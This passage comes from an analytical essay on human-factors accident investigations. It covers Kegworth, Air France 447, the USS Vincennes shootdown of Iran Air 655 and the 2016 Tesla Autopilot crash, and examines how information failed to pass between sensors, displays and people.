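Only the early reaction and the unread instruments are plainly faults in what the pilots did. The other factors concern their training, the behaviour of the engine and the silence from the cabin. Trimble also criticised the display, writing that a warning on the vibration gauges showing which engine was affected would probably have prevented the error. Yet he attributed the wrong diagnosis to the pilots' haste, not to incorrect instrument readings. The two statements are compatible, since a correct reading can still be easy to miss, but they show that the official report already covered causes well beyond the pilots' actions.

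Plant's main contribution is to explain the pilots' haste and their neglect of the gauge by what they had learned, whereas a reader of the official list might see two lapses. She adds almost no new facts, and she is sometimes guessing when she goes beyond the report, as when she suggests that talk in crew rooms helped shape pilots' low opinion of the display.

Plant also explains the haste differently from Trimble. She argues that the pilots acted automatically because they did not realise that the situation was new to them. Trimble thought that its severity and strangeness put them under stress, and that people under stress want to settle quickly on a known problem. The recordings do not show which explanation is right. The first officer's hesitation between "left" and "right" fits Trimble's account better, but he also told the controllers that it looked like an engine fire, which suggests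 that the crew had mistaken an unfamiliar failure for a familiar one, as Plant argues.

The DSA approach usefully treats the gauge and the attendants as parts of one problem, because each had information that the pilots lacked. For practical purposes, though, Trimble had already dealt with both by recommending an attention-getting signal for the vibration gauges and joint emergency exercises for pilots and cabin crew.

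## Air France 447: what the sensors, displays and pilots did not pass on

The instruments at Kegworth showed which engine had failed. On Air France flight 447 the engines worked until the end, but the airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in the early hours of 1 June 2009. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the fault began, killing all 228 people on board.

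The French investigation authority, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), waited almost two years for the flight recorders, which a search team raised from the seabed in May 2011. Its *Final Report* (2012) reconstructed the flight second by second.

### Iced tubes, control laws and the stall

An airliner calculates its airspeed from the difference between two air pressures, which grows as the aircraft flies faster. A pitot tube, a probe that points forwards into the airflow, measures the total pressure. Other sensors measure the static pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three pitot tubes, each supplying a separate speed measurement, so a fault in one still leaves two good measurements.

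Electric heaters normally keep the tubes clear, but at high altitude a cloud can contain more ice crystals than the heaters can melt, and the crystals pile up inside the tube. The measured total pressure then drops towards the static pressure, and the indicated speed drops with it, although the aircraft has not slowed. In a BEA example, an A330 cruising at 272 knots appears to be flying at 97. The indicated altitude is also about 300 feet too low, because the computers use the speed to correct the altitude. The tube usually clears within a minute or two.

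False speeds affect the controls as well as the displays. A330 pilots steer with sidesticks, and computers convert the stick movements into movements of the control surfaces using a set of rules called a control law. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. In normal law, the computers limit this angle so that the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. The computers use the middle value of the three speeds and discard any one that differs too much from the others. If the remaining two also disagree, or if the speed seems to fall by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law.

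In alternate law, that limit no longer applies. Instead, a synthetic voice repeating "stall", a cricket sound and a light warn the pilots. In cruise at Mach 0.8 (eight-tenths of the speed of sound), an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack sets off the warning, and no instrument shows the pilots the angle.

Three tubes protect the aircraft well against a fault in one of them, but much less well against ice, which can block several at once.

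### The last minutes of the flight

Shortly before 2:02 UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night, on the edge of a belt of storms. The pilot flying, aged 32, sat on the right and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The other co-pilot, aged 37, had 4,479 and had taken the captain's seat as pilot not flying.

At 2:10:05, with ice probably blocking at least two of the tubes, the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law. A gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying took over and moved the stick from side to side to level the wings, but he also pulled it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. The pilot not flying noticed the climb and told him several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, which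 slowed the climb but did not stop it.

The stall warning began to sound continuously at 2:10:51. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the sidestick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. When the captain returned at 2:11:42, it was descending through about 35,000 feet at roughly 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still up and an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. Nobody in the cockpit had mentioned a stall by the time the recordings stopped at 2:14:28.

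### What the crew had not settled beforehand

Salmon and colleagues end their first phase when the autopilot disconnects, and list six concepts that were missing during it. Four concern the captain's departure. He had not taken in how worried the pilot flying was about the weather, decided whether to climb, given any instructions for crossing the storms, or said what each co-pilot's role would be while he rested.

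For nearly half an hour, the pilot flying had repeatedly raised the idea of climbing above the clouds, and the BEA noticed some anxiety in his insistence. The captain preferred to wait and see. He made the pilot flying his deputy after little more than a question about his qualifications. Just afterwards he woke the other co-pilot, who had over five times as many hours on the type and held a management post at the airline. This more senior co-pilot soon took the lead in practice, although nobody had put him in charge.

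The reanalysis treats these omissions as absent transactions, but their effect on the crash was indirect at most. The BEA found no fault in the handover that would have changed later events if corrected. It did think the pilot flying was more tense when the autopilot disconnected because the captain had not responded to his worry about turbulence. The turbulence stayed light, however.

The other two missing concepts are the risk of losing the speed readings and the freezing of the tubes. Neither co-pilot mentioned the risk. The airline's pilots had access to information about earlier incidents, but according to the BEA it had not led crews to think of blocked tubes as a threat in cruise. In distributed situation awareness terms, the airline had sent a message, but no transaction took place because the pilots' awareness had not changed. Salmon and colleagues name only the two co-pilots as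 the agents in this failure, leaving out the airline's part in it.

### Messages without a diagnosis

The A330's Electronic Centralized Aircraft Monitor (ECAM) is a screen that lists faults and actions for the crew. In the second phase, after the autopilot had disconnected, it showed a series of messages about systems that had dropped out or changed. None of them indicated a problem with the airspeed or directed the crew to the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Salmon and colleagues classify the series of messages as an inappropriate transaction, and the missing reason for the disconnection and the missing procedure as two absent transactions.

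The BEA's technical analysis makes these gaps look worse. A monitoring function meant to react to events such as the icing of several pitot tubes had switched the controls to alternate law. The aircraft's computers therefore had something close to a diagnosis, but no display showed it to the pilots. One line on the screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The BEA thought this could lead a crew to believe that flying too fast was the main danger, and to raise the nose to slow down.

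Both pilots remarked within seconds that something was wrong with the speeds. Neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which requires a crew to switch off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and thrust. Both had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous six months, but without the series of ECAM messages, so the real event looked different.

The pilot not flying also could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the stick, and in the dark and in cloud he had no horizon to judge the nose angle by. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to achieve. Salmon and colleagues list his control inputs and his intentions as separate absent transactions. They suggest that the pilots should have talked about the inputs and that the sidesticks should also have made them apparent, so that if one channel failed, the other could still convey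 them. The pilot not flying saw on his instruments that the aircraft was climbing, but he did not know the cause. When the climb eased, he apparently concluded that his colleague was correcting it, and went back to looking for the fault.

Salmon and colleagues' published list of failures, which they offer as examples, omits two other exchanges from this phase. One involved the flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's display that show where to steer. The bars disappeared when the speeds disagreed and reappeared automatically when two speeds matched. After reappearing once, they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and later one of 1,400. The BEA thought the pilot flying was probably trying to follow them, and the unreliable airspeed procedure requires crews to switch them off to prevent this. In the four-part scheme, this would be an inappropriate transaction. It is important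 because it may explain why the pilot pulled back on the sidestick.

In the other exchange, the pilot not flying tried to help by switching the right-hand display, used by the pilot flying, to a different source of speed data. His own display had been correct since 2:10:36, and the right-hand one was about to recover. The new source was still iced, so the right-hand display showed a false speed for several seconds longer.

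By contrast, one missing concept on the list could hardly have helped the pilots. The aircraft had tried three times to establish a data link with the air traffic control centre at Dakar. The first two attempts failed because the centre's system had no flight plan for the aircraft, and the third because the new flight plan lacked the full registration. Salmon and colleagues point out that with a connection, the loss of altitude would have generated an alert on the controller's screen. In the BEA's simulation, the system received a message about a change of altitude at 2:10 but produced its warning only at 2:17, more than two minutes after the impact. The alert might have led to an earlier search.

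### What the captain did not learn

In the third phase, after the captain returned, the main missing concepts are the stall, the nose-up inputs and a diagnosis. The co-pilots told the captain that they had lost control and tried everything. Salmon and colleagues call this an incomplete transaction because he did not learn the order of events. The altimeter made his task harder because the aircraft was falling rapidly but was still close to its height when he had left the cockpit.

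The captain also did not know that the co-pilots had just competed for the controls. At 2:11:37, five seconds before he came in, the pilot not flying announced that he was taking over. The pilot flying took control back almost at once without saying so. Salmon and colleagues mention the first takeover but not the second, which by their own definition was another absent transaction. It left control with the pilot who was pulling back on the stick.

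At 2:13:40 the pilot flying finally said that he had been holding the stick back the whole time. Everyone in the cockpit now had the information they had been missing, but the aircraft was below 10,000 feet. The BEA judged that even at 2:12, when the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet, only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

The table shows a selection of the 15 failures that Salmon and colleagues list.

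| Failure type | What went wrong | Phase | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The captain did not discover how worried the pilot flying was about the weather. | 1 | Captain, pilot flying |
| Absent | No message said that the pitot tubes had frozen. | 1 | Pitot tubes, displays, both co-pilots |
| Absent | The ECAM did not show the appropriate procedure. | 2 | ECAM, both co-pilots |
| Absent | The pilot not flying did not know about the nose-up inputs. | 2 | Both co-pilots, sidesticks |
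| Inappropriate | The tubes supplied false speed information. | 1 | Pitot tubes, cockpit systems |
| Inappropriate | The ECAM displayed a succession of confusing messages. | 2 | ECAM, both co-pilots |
| Incomplete | The captain did not get a full account of events. | 3 | All three pilots |
| Misunderstood | The co-pilots did not act on the stall warnings as warnings of a stall. | 2 and 3 | Stall warning, both co-pilots |

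### The stall warning that stopped during the stall

"Misunderstood" may be the wrong word for the stall warning, because it implies that the pilots took in the message, and the BEA could not rule out that they never identified the sound. An altitude alert had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. Studies that the BEA cites suggest that people under a heavy workload can fail to register a rare alarm that conflicts with what they see. If that happened here, the pilots missed the warning, much as the vibration gauge went unread at Kegworth.

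The stall warning was also intermittent, which a single table entry does not show. It first sounded about five seconds after the disconnection, for roughly a second, and then again for less than half a second. The BEA calculated that the second warning should have lasted about two seconds longer and that another should have followed shortly afterwards. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on speed. All three Pitot tubes were probably iced, and the calculated speed was so low that the trigger point jumped to about 10 degrees, far above the actual angle, and the warning stopped. The pilot not flying, who had heard a fragment of the warning, asked "What is that?" An analyst could classify the interrupted warning as an incomplete transaction that originated in the tubes.

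The longer interruption came after the aircraft had stalled. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and the stall warning cannot sound. The designers included this rule to prevent false alarms, because the angle sensors need a certain airflow to work. At about 2:11:45, the measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. Whenever the angle of attack was treated as valid again during the rest of the flight, it was at least 35 degrees.

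About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid, and the stall warning came back. A pilot who did not know the 60-knot rule could have thought that lowering the nose had caused the problem, but the recordings do not show whether anyone did. The warning also did not follow a simple pattern. It came back ten times in all, and the BEA matched two of those returns to nose-up inputs. The BEA draws a more limited conclusion, that the repeated starts and stops made it harder for the captain to work out what was happening.

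Salmon and colleagues do not list the interruption of the stall warning separately. Under their definitions, the silence was an absent transaction, because the pilots needed a warning and no agent began one. The failure started between machines, when false or unusable speeds led the computers to discard the angle of attack. The warning's return is harder to classify because its content was correct and complete, so it would count as misunderstood only if a pilot took it as a reaction to his pushing the nose down. Each of the four types describes a single exchange, but the problem here was the sequence of correct warnings and silences.

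### Did the system lose awareness before the crew did?

Salmon and colleagues emphasise that the exchange that set off the emergency involved no people. The tubes supplied false measurements to the cockpit systems, so in their account the equipment lost awareness of the speed first. Other failures followed between the equipment and the pilots, and among the pilots. They argue that the cockpit systems should have provided much of the missing information, and conclude that it is wrong to attribute the loss of awareness to the crew alone.

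The failure between the machines started the emergency, but the captain's omissions, which are on the same list, came before it. Of the 15 failures, one involves only machines, seven involve machines and pilots, and seven involve only pilots. This split supports the claim that failures occurred throughout the cockpit, but it does not show that the equipment contributed more than the pilots did.

The reanalysis also differs less from the official investigation than the BEA's summary suggests. Of the six events that the summary lists as leading to the accident, five are things the pilots did wrong or failed to do, so on its own it looks like a finding of pilot error. But the BEA's analysis traces most of those five to training, displays and alarms, and the BEA issued 41 safety recommendations. Nearly everything in the reanalysis comes from that analysis. Salmon and colleagues add a way of treating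 a frozen tube, a hidden sidestick and an unanswered worry as failures of the same kind.

### What other crews did when their speeds failed

A defender of the older view could reply that the warning did sound for 54 seconds, and that the pilot flying did the opposite of what it required. The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds after the disconnection without any input from him, and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side but its altitude would have changed little. The false speeds therefore did not push the aircraft into the climb. From about 2:11:06, all three speeds on the displays were correct and agreed with each other for roughly half a minute.

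The BEA also reviewed 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. All the aircraft stayed within the limits of safe flight, and all the crews eventually got the autopilot back. The aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, except for five whose crews deliberately descended after a stall warning. The longest continuous loss of valid speed readings lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds, much longer than on flight 447.

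The same review also contains evidence against the system. As far as the BEA could tell, none of the 13 crews applied the unreliable airspeed procedure, and four did not recognise that the airspeed was unreliable. The stall warning sounded in nine cases. The BEA also examined accounts from 17 similar events, some of which overlap with the 13. Many of these crews found the warning surprising and thought it inconsistent with their situation, and some had trouble choosing a procedure amid so many alarms. The airspeed procedure was the official safeguard, but the crews came through because they used ordinary flying skill to hold the aircraft roughly level or descend.

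Thirteen safe flights are also weaker evidence than they seem. Even if one in ten such events ended in a crash, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing no crashes in 13 events (0.9^13 ≈ 0.25). The sample is biased towards good outcomes as well, because the BEA included only events with a crew report, and crews seldom file one after a crash.

For that reason, it left out a 2003 flight in which an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM lost its airspeed readings, but it described the flight separately. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. The stall warning sounded several times. Each time, the pilots pushed the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The crew of flight 447 were therefore not the only pilots to pull back at first when startled. Unlike them, the TAM pilots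 responded to the stall warning and promptly corrected the aircraft's pitch.

To separate the two explanations, the BEA suggested asking whether another crew in the same cockpit would have behaved in the same way. Another crew would probably also have been surprised, left the procedure unused and doubted the warning, so retraining or replacing these pilots would have left the next crew with the same difficulties. But another crew probably would not have kept pulling back on the stick, since nothing comparable happened on the other flights. The accident therefore supports both explanations, because the system depended on pilots to fly correctly without a diagnosis, and this crew could not do so although most could.

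The failed exchanges explain why nobody corrected the pilot flying in time, but not why he kept pulling back. The BEA could not determine the reason. It examined his seat and thought an awkward seating position was an unlikely cause. It considered several other explanations possible, including his earlier wish to climb, fixation on the roll and the messages, and fear of flying too fast. He may also have remembered the response to a stall warning just after take-off, which is full thrust with the nose about 12.5 degrees up. In the perceptual cycle model, this would be a schema, learned for low altitude but applied at 37,000 feet, where the engines did not have enough thrust to make it work.

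## Iran Air 655: correct data in the ship's computer, a wrong picture in the control room

The crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* had accurate data throughout, unlike the pilots of Air France 447, but still mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, the ship fired two missiles at Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The plane was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai.

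Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American investigation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his findings, with comments by General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner's position, speed and altitude second by second, so Fogarty could compare the data with what the crew remembered. He wrote 18 years before the theory of distributed situation awareness appeared, so applying its four types of transaction failure to the *Vincennes* is an interpretation of his evidence and not one of his findings.

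### The ship's computer and the people around it

Aegis, the ship's combat system, used a long-range radar and computers to follow many ships and aircraft, display them as symbols and direct weapons at them. It exchanged this information with other warships over a radio data link. Each ship or aircraft it followed had a track number that crews could use to refer to it. Aegis could not determine what type of aircraft it was following, and Crowe wrote that this was still a matter for human judgment.

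The crew made that judgment in the combat information center, the ship's control room. Captain Will Rogers sat facing large screens, with an air-warfare adviser on his left and another officer directing the fight against the boats. The adviser also had to report by radio to the regional commander. An air-warfare coordinator sat at a separate group of consoles with the operators who tracked aircraft. These operators included an identification supervisor, who tried to establish whose each aircraft was, and a tactical information coordinator, who reported on aircraft movements. They all spoke to one another and to the captain over internal voice circuits.

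### Seven minutes

The *Vincennes* and the frigate *Montgomery* had opened fire on the boats at 06:43 UTC. Some of the boats had earlier shot at the cruiser's helicopter. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Flight 655 took off from there 27 minutes late, at 06:47.

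| Time (UTC) | The airliner, from the ship's data | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders require for any track that starts in Iran. |
| 06:48 | 2,500 feet, 44 miles | The computer adopts a new track number for it. |
| 06:49 | 4,000 feet, 40 miles | The ship sends its first radio warning. |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14. One of the ship's guns jams. |
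| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | The adviser tells the regional commander that the ship intends to fire at 20 miles. The commander agrees but wants a warning first. |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles | Rogers decides to wait. |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | Another frigate, the *Sides*, sends the last warning on the civil distress frequency. |
| 06:54 | 12,370 feet, 12 miles | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile hits at 06:54:43, when the airliner is at 13,500 feet. |

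The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep a working gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible air threat, and in that time the boats took up much of his attention.

### A military code from somewhere else

Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio signal with a code. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 transmitted the Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missile hit. At about 06:50, the identification supervisor saw the Mode II code 1100 on a separate indicator. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 over the voice circuit.

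Fogarty traced the mistake to how the indicator worked. It picked up replies from one limited area at a time. When the supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway, that area was around Bandar Abbas. The area did not follow the airliner's symbol across his screen. An operator had to move it by hand, and the supervisor left it in place for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the code. Nobody identified that aircraft, and the explanation remains a plausible reconstruction.

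An analyst could call this an inappropriate transaction, because the indicator supplied a code from the wrong aircraft, or a misunderstood one, because the code was probably genuine and the supervisor misjudged where it came from. Depending on the label, the same facts point to the equipment or to its operator.

The crew had a chance to correct the error when the information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. He nevertheless reported the aircraft to other ships as an F-14. Another operator labelled its symbol "F-14" on a large screen, where a crew member's inference now appeared alongside the radar's measurements. An air controller later remembered seeing the military code, Mode II, on his own console, but the recordings show that the main computer never held a Mode II code for this track.

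Crowe did not think this error was critical. He argued that an attacker could use a civil code as a disguise, and that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have counted as "unknown, assumed enemy".

### Climbing in the data, descending on the voice circuit

According to Fogarty, the altitudes that reached Captain Rogers were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, 20 seconds before he turned the key. The information coordinator then reported that the airliner was descending. He said he had used every gap on the circuit to give updates because he worried that the gunboats were distracting the others. The adviser relayed the report of a descent to Rogers as fact.

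The large screens could not show altitude in real time. Each console had a small read-out that listed altitude as a number, along with course, speed, bearing and range, but did not indicate whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Flight 655 climbed at an average of about 1,800 feet a minute, or 30 feet a second, so two readings taken five seconds apart would have differed by only about 150 feet in a five-digit number. To notice the climb, an operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare it with the new one, while also following other aircraft.

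The range, by contrast, was falling steadily. Fogarty suggested that the information coordinator might have read out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or might have confused range with altitude himself. Either mistake would make an approaching aircraft seem to be descending. An arrow or the word "climbing" beside the altitude would have made both mistakes easier to catch.

The missing trend does not fully explain the error. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of firing, when the airliner was above 12,000, and a single correct reading would have ruled that out. Crist pointed out that the adviser had a read-out directly in front of him and did not check it. Operators warning the airliner on the distress frequencies had also given its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, shortly before their colleagues reported on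 the internal circuit that it was descending.

The memories are poor evidence of what people believed before the shot. Fogarty found that one man's figure of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's altitude about half a minute after the missile hit, when the plane was falling towards the sea. Some of the crew remembered the descent starting 20 or more miles away. The information coordinator remembered no change between 15 and 11 miles, and said he then gave a report at each mile. The airliner was 12 miles away at 06:54:00 and 10 miles away at 06:54:19, so by his account the first report of a descent came at about the moment Rogers turned the key.

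Crowe placed the report of a descent earlier, 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, but doubted that it was decisive. Crist thought the adviser's last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

### One number for two aircraft

The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner over the data link under track number 4474. Within about a minute, the *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131. The *Vincennes*'s computer correctly matched the two reports, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS *Manchester*, joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman.

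The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* makes this reuse central to the accident. In its account, Rogers asked about track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the friendly aircraft, but he thought it described the airliner. The four types of transaction failure do not quite fit this exchange. The reply was complete and accurate, and it answered Rogers's question, but the track number no longer referred to the aircraft he had in mind.

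Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the data link, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This rules out one kind of computer error, but a person could still have used the old number. His timeline has no entry for the captain's question, but the captain would have asked it on an internal circuit that is not on Fogarty's list of the circuits the ship recorded that morning.

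Some of his evidence fits the later account. At 06:52 an operator on the *Vincennes* called up track 4474 for five seconds, and its recorded speed was 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, though it was flying at about 380. The similarity is suggestive, but their memories were wrong in other respects. The reuse of the track number also cannot explain the F-14 identification, which came before HMS *Manchester* joined the link. The crew could also have confused two aircraft without a duplicate number. One operator remembered saying on another circuit that "the contact" was losing altitude, without giving any number.

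### Scenario fulfillment

The recordings contradicted the testimony so sharply that Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They arrived after the formal hearing had closed. On their advice, he wrote that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. He used the term "scenario fulfillment" for making evidence fit a story a person already believes. He thought the reported military code convinced the information coordinator that he was tracking an F-14, and that the coordinator then unconsciously altered his reports to match an attack.

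In perceptual cycle terms, the crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 was a schema. The gun battle, the intelligence warnings and the F-14s at Bandar Abbas all gave them reasons for it, as did the previous year's attack in the Gulf, when an Iraqi aircraft hit an American frigate, the *Stark*. Scenario fulfillment would explain why the errors about altitude and speed both made the aircraft look more threatening.

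The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 explains the timing of the wrong altitude reports less well. The crew made that identification at about 06:50, but by Fogarty's account the captain kept getting correct altitudes for more than three minutes afterwards. If the belief distorted the reports, it did so only at the end, when the stress was greatest. Confusing range with altitude could also explain these reports, without any unconscious attempt to complete a story. Fogarty left both possibilities open.

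### An overloaded circuit and a weak check

In other parts of the report, the fault lies in how the team worked together. The navy had reserved the main internal voice circuit for the officers and coordinators, but operators at other stations had joined it. The extra load degraded the sound, the crew had to switch between two circuits, and they did not always say who was calling whom. A mistaken message could reach much of the room at once. Three other crew members supported the information coordinator's claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

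Rogers had also restructured the team for the Gulf. He gave the adviser beside him much of the responsibility for air defence, which left the air-warfare coordinator acting largely as a console operator. Fogarty thought the adviser's radio duties then made it harder for him to assess the aircraft himself. The air-warfare coordinator was inexperienced, and Crist concluded that the arrangement had removed a second check on information from the operators. The information coordinator saw the air-warfare coordinator as a weak leader and, in Fogarty's view, began to take the lead himself.

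The recordings show that the computer repeatedly prompted the coordinator to select a weapon, and that he repeatedly pressed the "engage" button instead. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. By then another operator had asked more than 20 times for permission to direct a radar beam at the target, and the coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The exchange with the computer is a clear misunderstood transaction, and because it was recorded, it does not depend on anybody's memory. It is evidence that the coordinator was struggling, but it does not explain why the crew took the airliner for a fighter.

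Fogarty still judged the ship's battle procedures sound and the rest of the air-defence team experienced. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a 1992 thesis included in The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*, put more weight on organisation and context than on stress. It used statistical methods, but its data came from Fogarty's report and Senate hearings.

### Doubts that did not change the decision

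At 06:51 an officer in the control room jumped up and told Rogers and the adviser that the aircraft was possibly commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The message was correct and both men could have heard it, but the crew continued to treat the aircraft as an F-14.

On the *Sides*, two crew members judged the track to be a civil flight and remembered telling their tactical officer, who did not recall being told. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the frigate's captain, David Carlson, also thought it was an airliner. He did not say so because he assumed that the crew of the *Vincennes*, with their better radar, knew more than he did. The cabin attendants at Kegworth kept silent for much the same reason.

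Fogarty gives a more limited account, in which Carlson judged that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship and turned his attention elsewhere. One of his reasons concerned what an F-14 could do against ships, which would hardly have mattered if he had already decided that the aircraft was an airliner. His silence was an absent transaction in both accounts, but only the later one has him withholding the identification that the *Vincennes* needed.

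Attempts to contact the airliner failed too. Of nine warnings, five went out on a military frequency that commercial aircraft were not expected to answer. The other four used the civil distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not monitoring while they climbed and spoke to controllers. He also found that the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The *Vincennes* had only one radio suitable for civil frequencies and kept it on the distress channel, so it could not also speak to air traffic control. Rogers counted the lack of a reply among his reasons for thinking the aircraft hostile.

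### What the Navy studied afterwards

The Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to study decisions of this kind. Its researchers simulated six Aegis control room workstations in a laboratory and examined the errors that teams typically made there. They also developed a decision support system with six display modules, which combined separate pieces of data so that officers could keep an accurate picture of events with less mental effort. Such a display addresses the problem of operators having to remember and compare altitudes.

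*A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Decision Support System* (Schmorrow, 1998) examined how usable the system was. After the programme's first seven years, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) set out plans for a last stage that would combine the system with team training. Such experiments can test whether better displays or training reduce a team's errors, but they cannot establish which error led Rogers to fire.

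### The ship's position and the Navy's account

The wrong picture spread from the control room to Washington. After the shootdown, the *Vincennes* reported an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots and using a military code. Crowe's first public account also described a fast, diving aircraft and placed it outside the normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted these accounts with Fogarty's findings, based on the recordings, that the airliner had been slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

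In warnings to the airliner, the crew of the *Vincennes* said the ship was operating in international waters, but Fogarty found that it had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle. The rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers there if they still posed an imminent threat, and he concluded that Rogers had applied them correctly. According to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*, the Iranian government took the opposing view that American forces had repeatedly provoked Iranian ones before recklessly shooting down the airliner.

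The dispute affects where a reanalysis should begin. An analyst who starts with the airliner's take-off will take the gun battle as given and study how the crew coped with it. Starting earlier means asking why the ship was pursuing boats so close to Iran, and whether the threat justified it. Crowe looked further back and held Iran mainly responsible, arguing that its boats had started the fighting and that it had let an airliner fly into the battle.

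Any reanalysis is also limited by the gaps in Fogarty's evidence. He had neither the airliner's flight recorders nor its wreckage, and nearly all the testimony came from American crews. The computers also did not save what Rogers, his adviser, or the officer directing the surface battle did at their consoles. The recordings prove that the correct altitude was available to the adviser, but only his testimony indicates that he relied on what his colleagues told him.

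## Williston 2016: what months of driving with Autopilot taught the driver to expect

Joshua Brown died in a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. He was using Autopilot when a truck turned across the road ahead, and neither he nor the car braked. He had probably been forming his wrong picture for months, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* formed theirs within minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the trip in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

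### Thirty-seven minutes on Autopilot

Autopilot combined cruise control with Autosteer. The cruise control held the speed the driver chose and slowed for vehicles ahead, and Autosteer kept the car in its lane. The driver still had to watch the road and be ready to take over.

Brown's last trip took 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. The car used torque, the slight turning force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel, to gauge whether he was paying attention. It detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The message "Hold Steering Wheel" appeared seven times, and six of those times he did not respond until a chime sounded. A second, louder chime never sounded, so he must have touched the wheel soon after each first chime.

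One minute and 51 seconds before the crash, the driver set the cruise speed to 74 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit. He did nothing further to control the car. The oncoming truck turned left across his lanes into a side road. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and ran on for about 910 feet. The truck driver was unhurt, and the police cited him for failing to give way.

### Why neither the car nor the driver braked

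According to the NTSB, Tesla had not designed the car's systems to identify a vehicle crossing its path. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, closed a defect inquiry into Autopilot and automatic braking, it explained that the car braked automatically only if both the camera and the radar indicated a threat (NHTSA, 2017). The camera's software identified vehicles by comparing them with a large set of images of the backs of vehicles, so it did not classify the side of a trailer as a true target. The radar was set up to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car.

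Designers make automatic braking selective so that cars don't brake for harmless objects. None of the dozen manufacturers that NHTSA surveyed had designed it to respond to crossing traffic in models up to 2016. On a test track, a Mercedes did no better than a Tesla in this situation. Unlike the pitot tubes of flight 447, which had supplied false data, the Tesla's sensors worked as designed, in a situation the designers had left to the driver.

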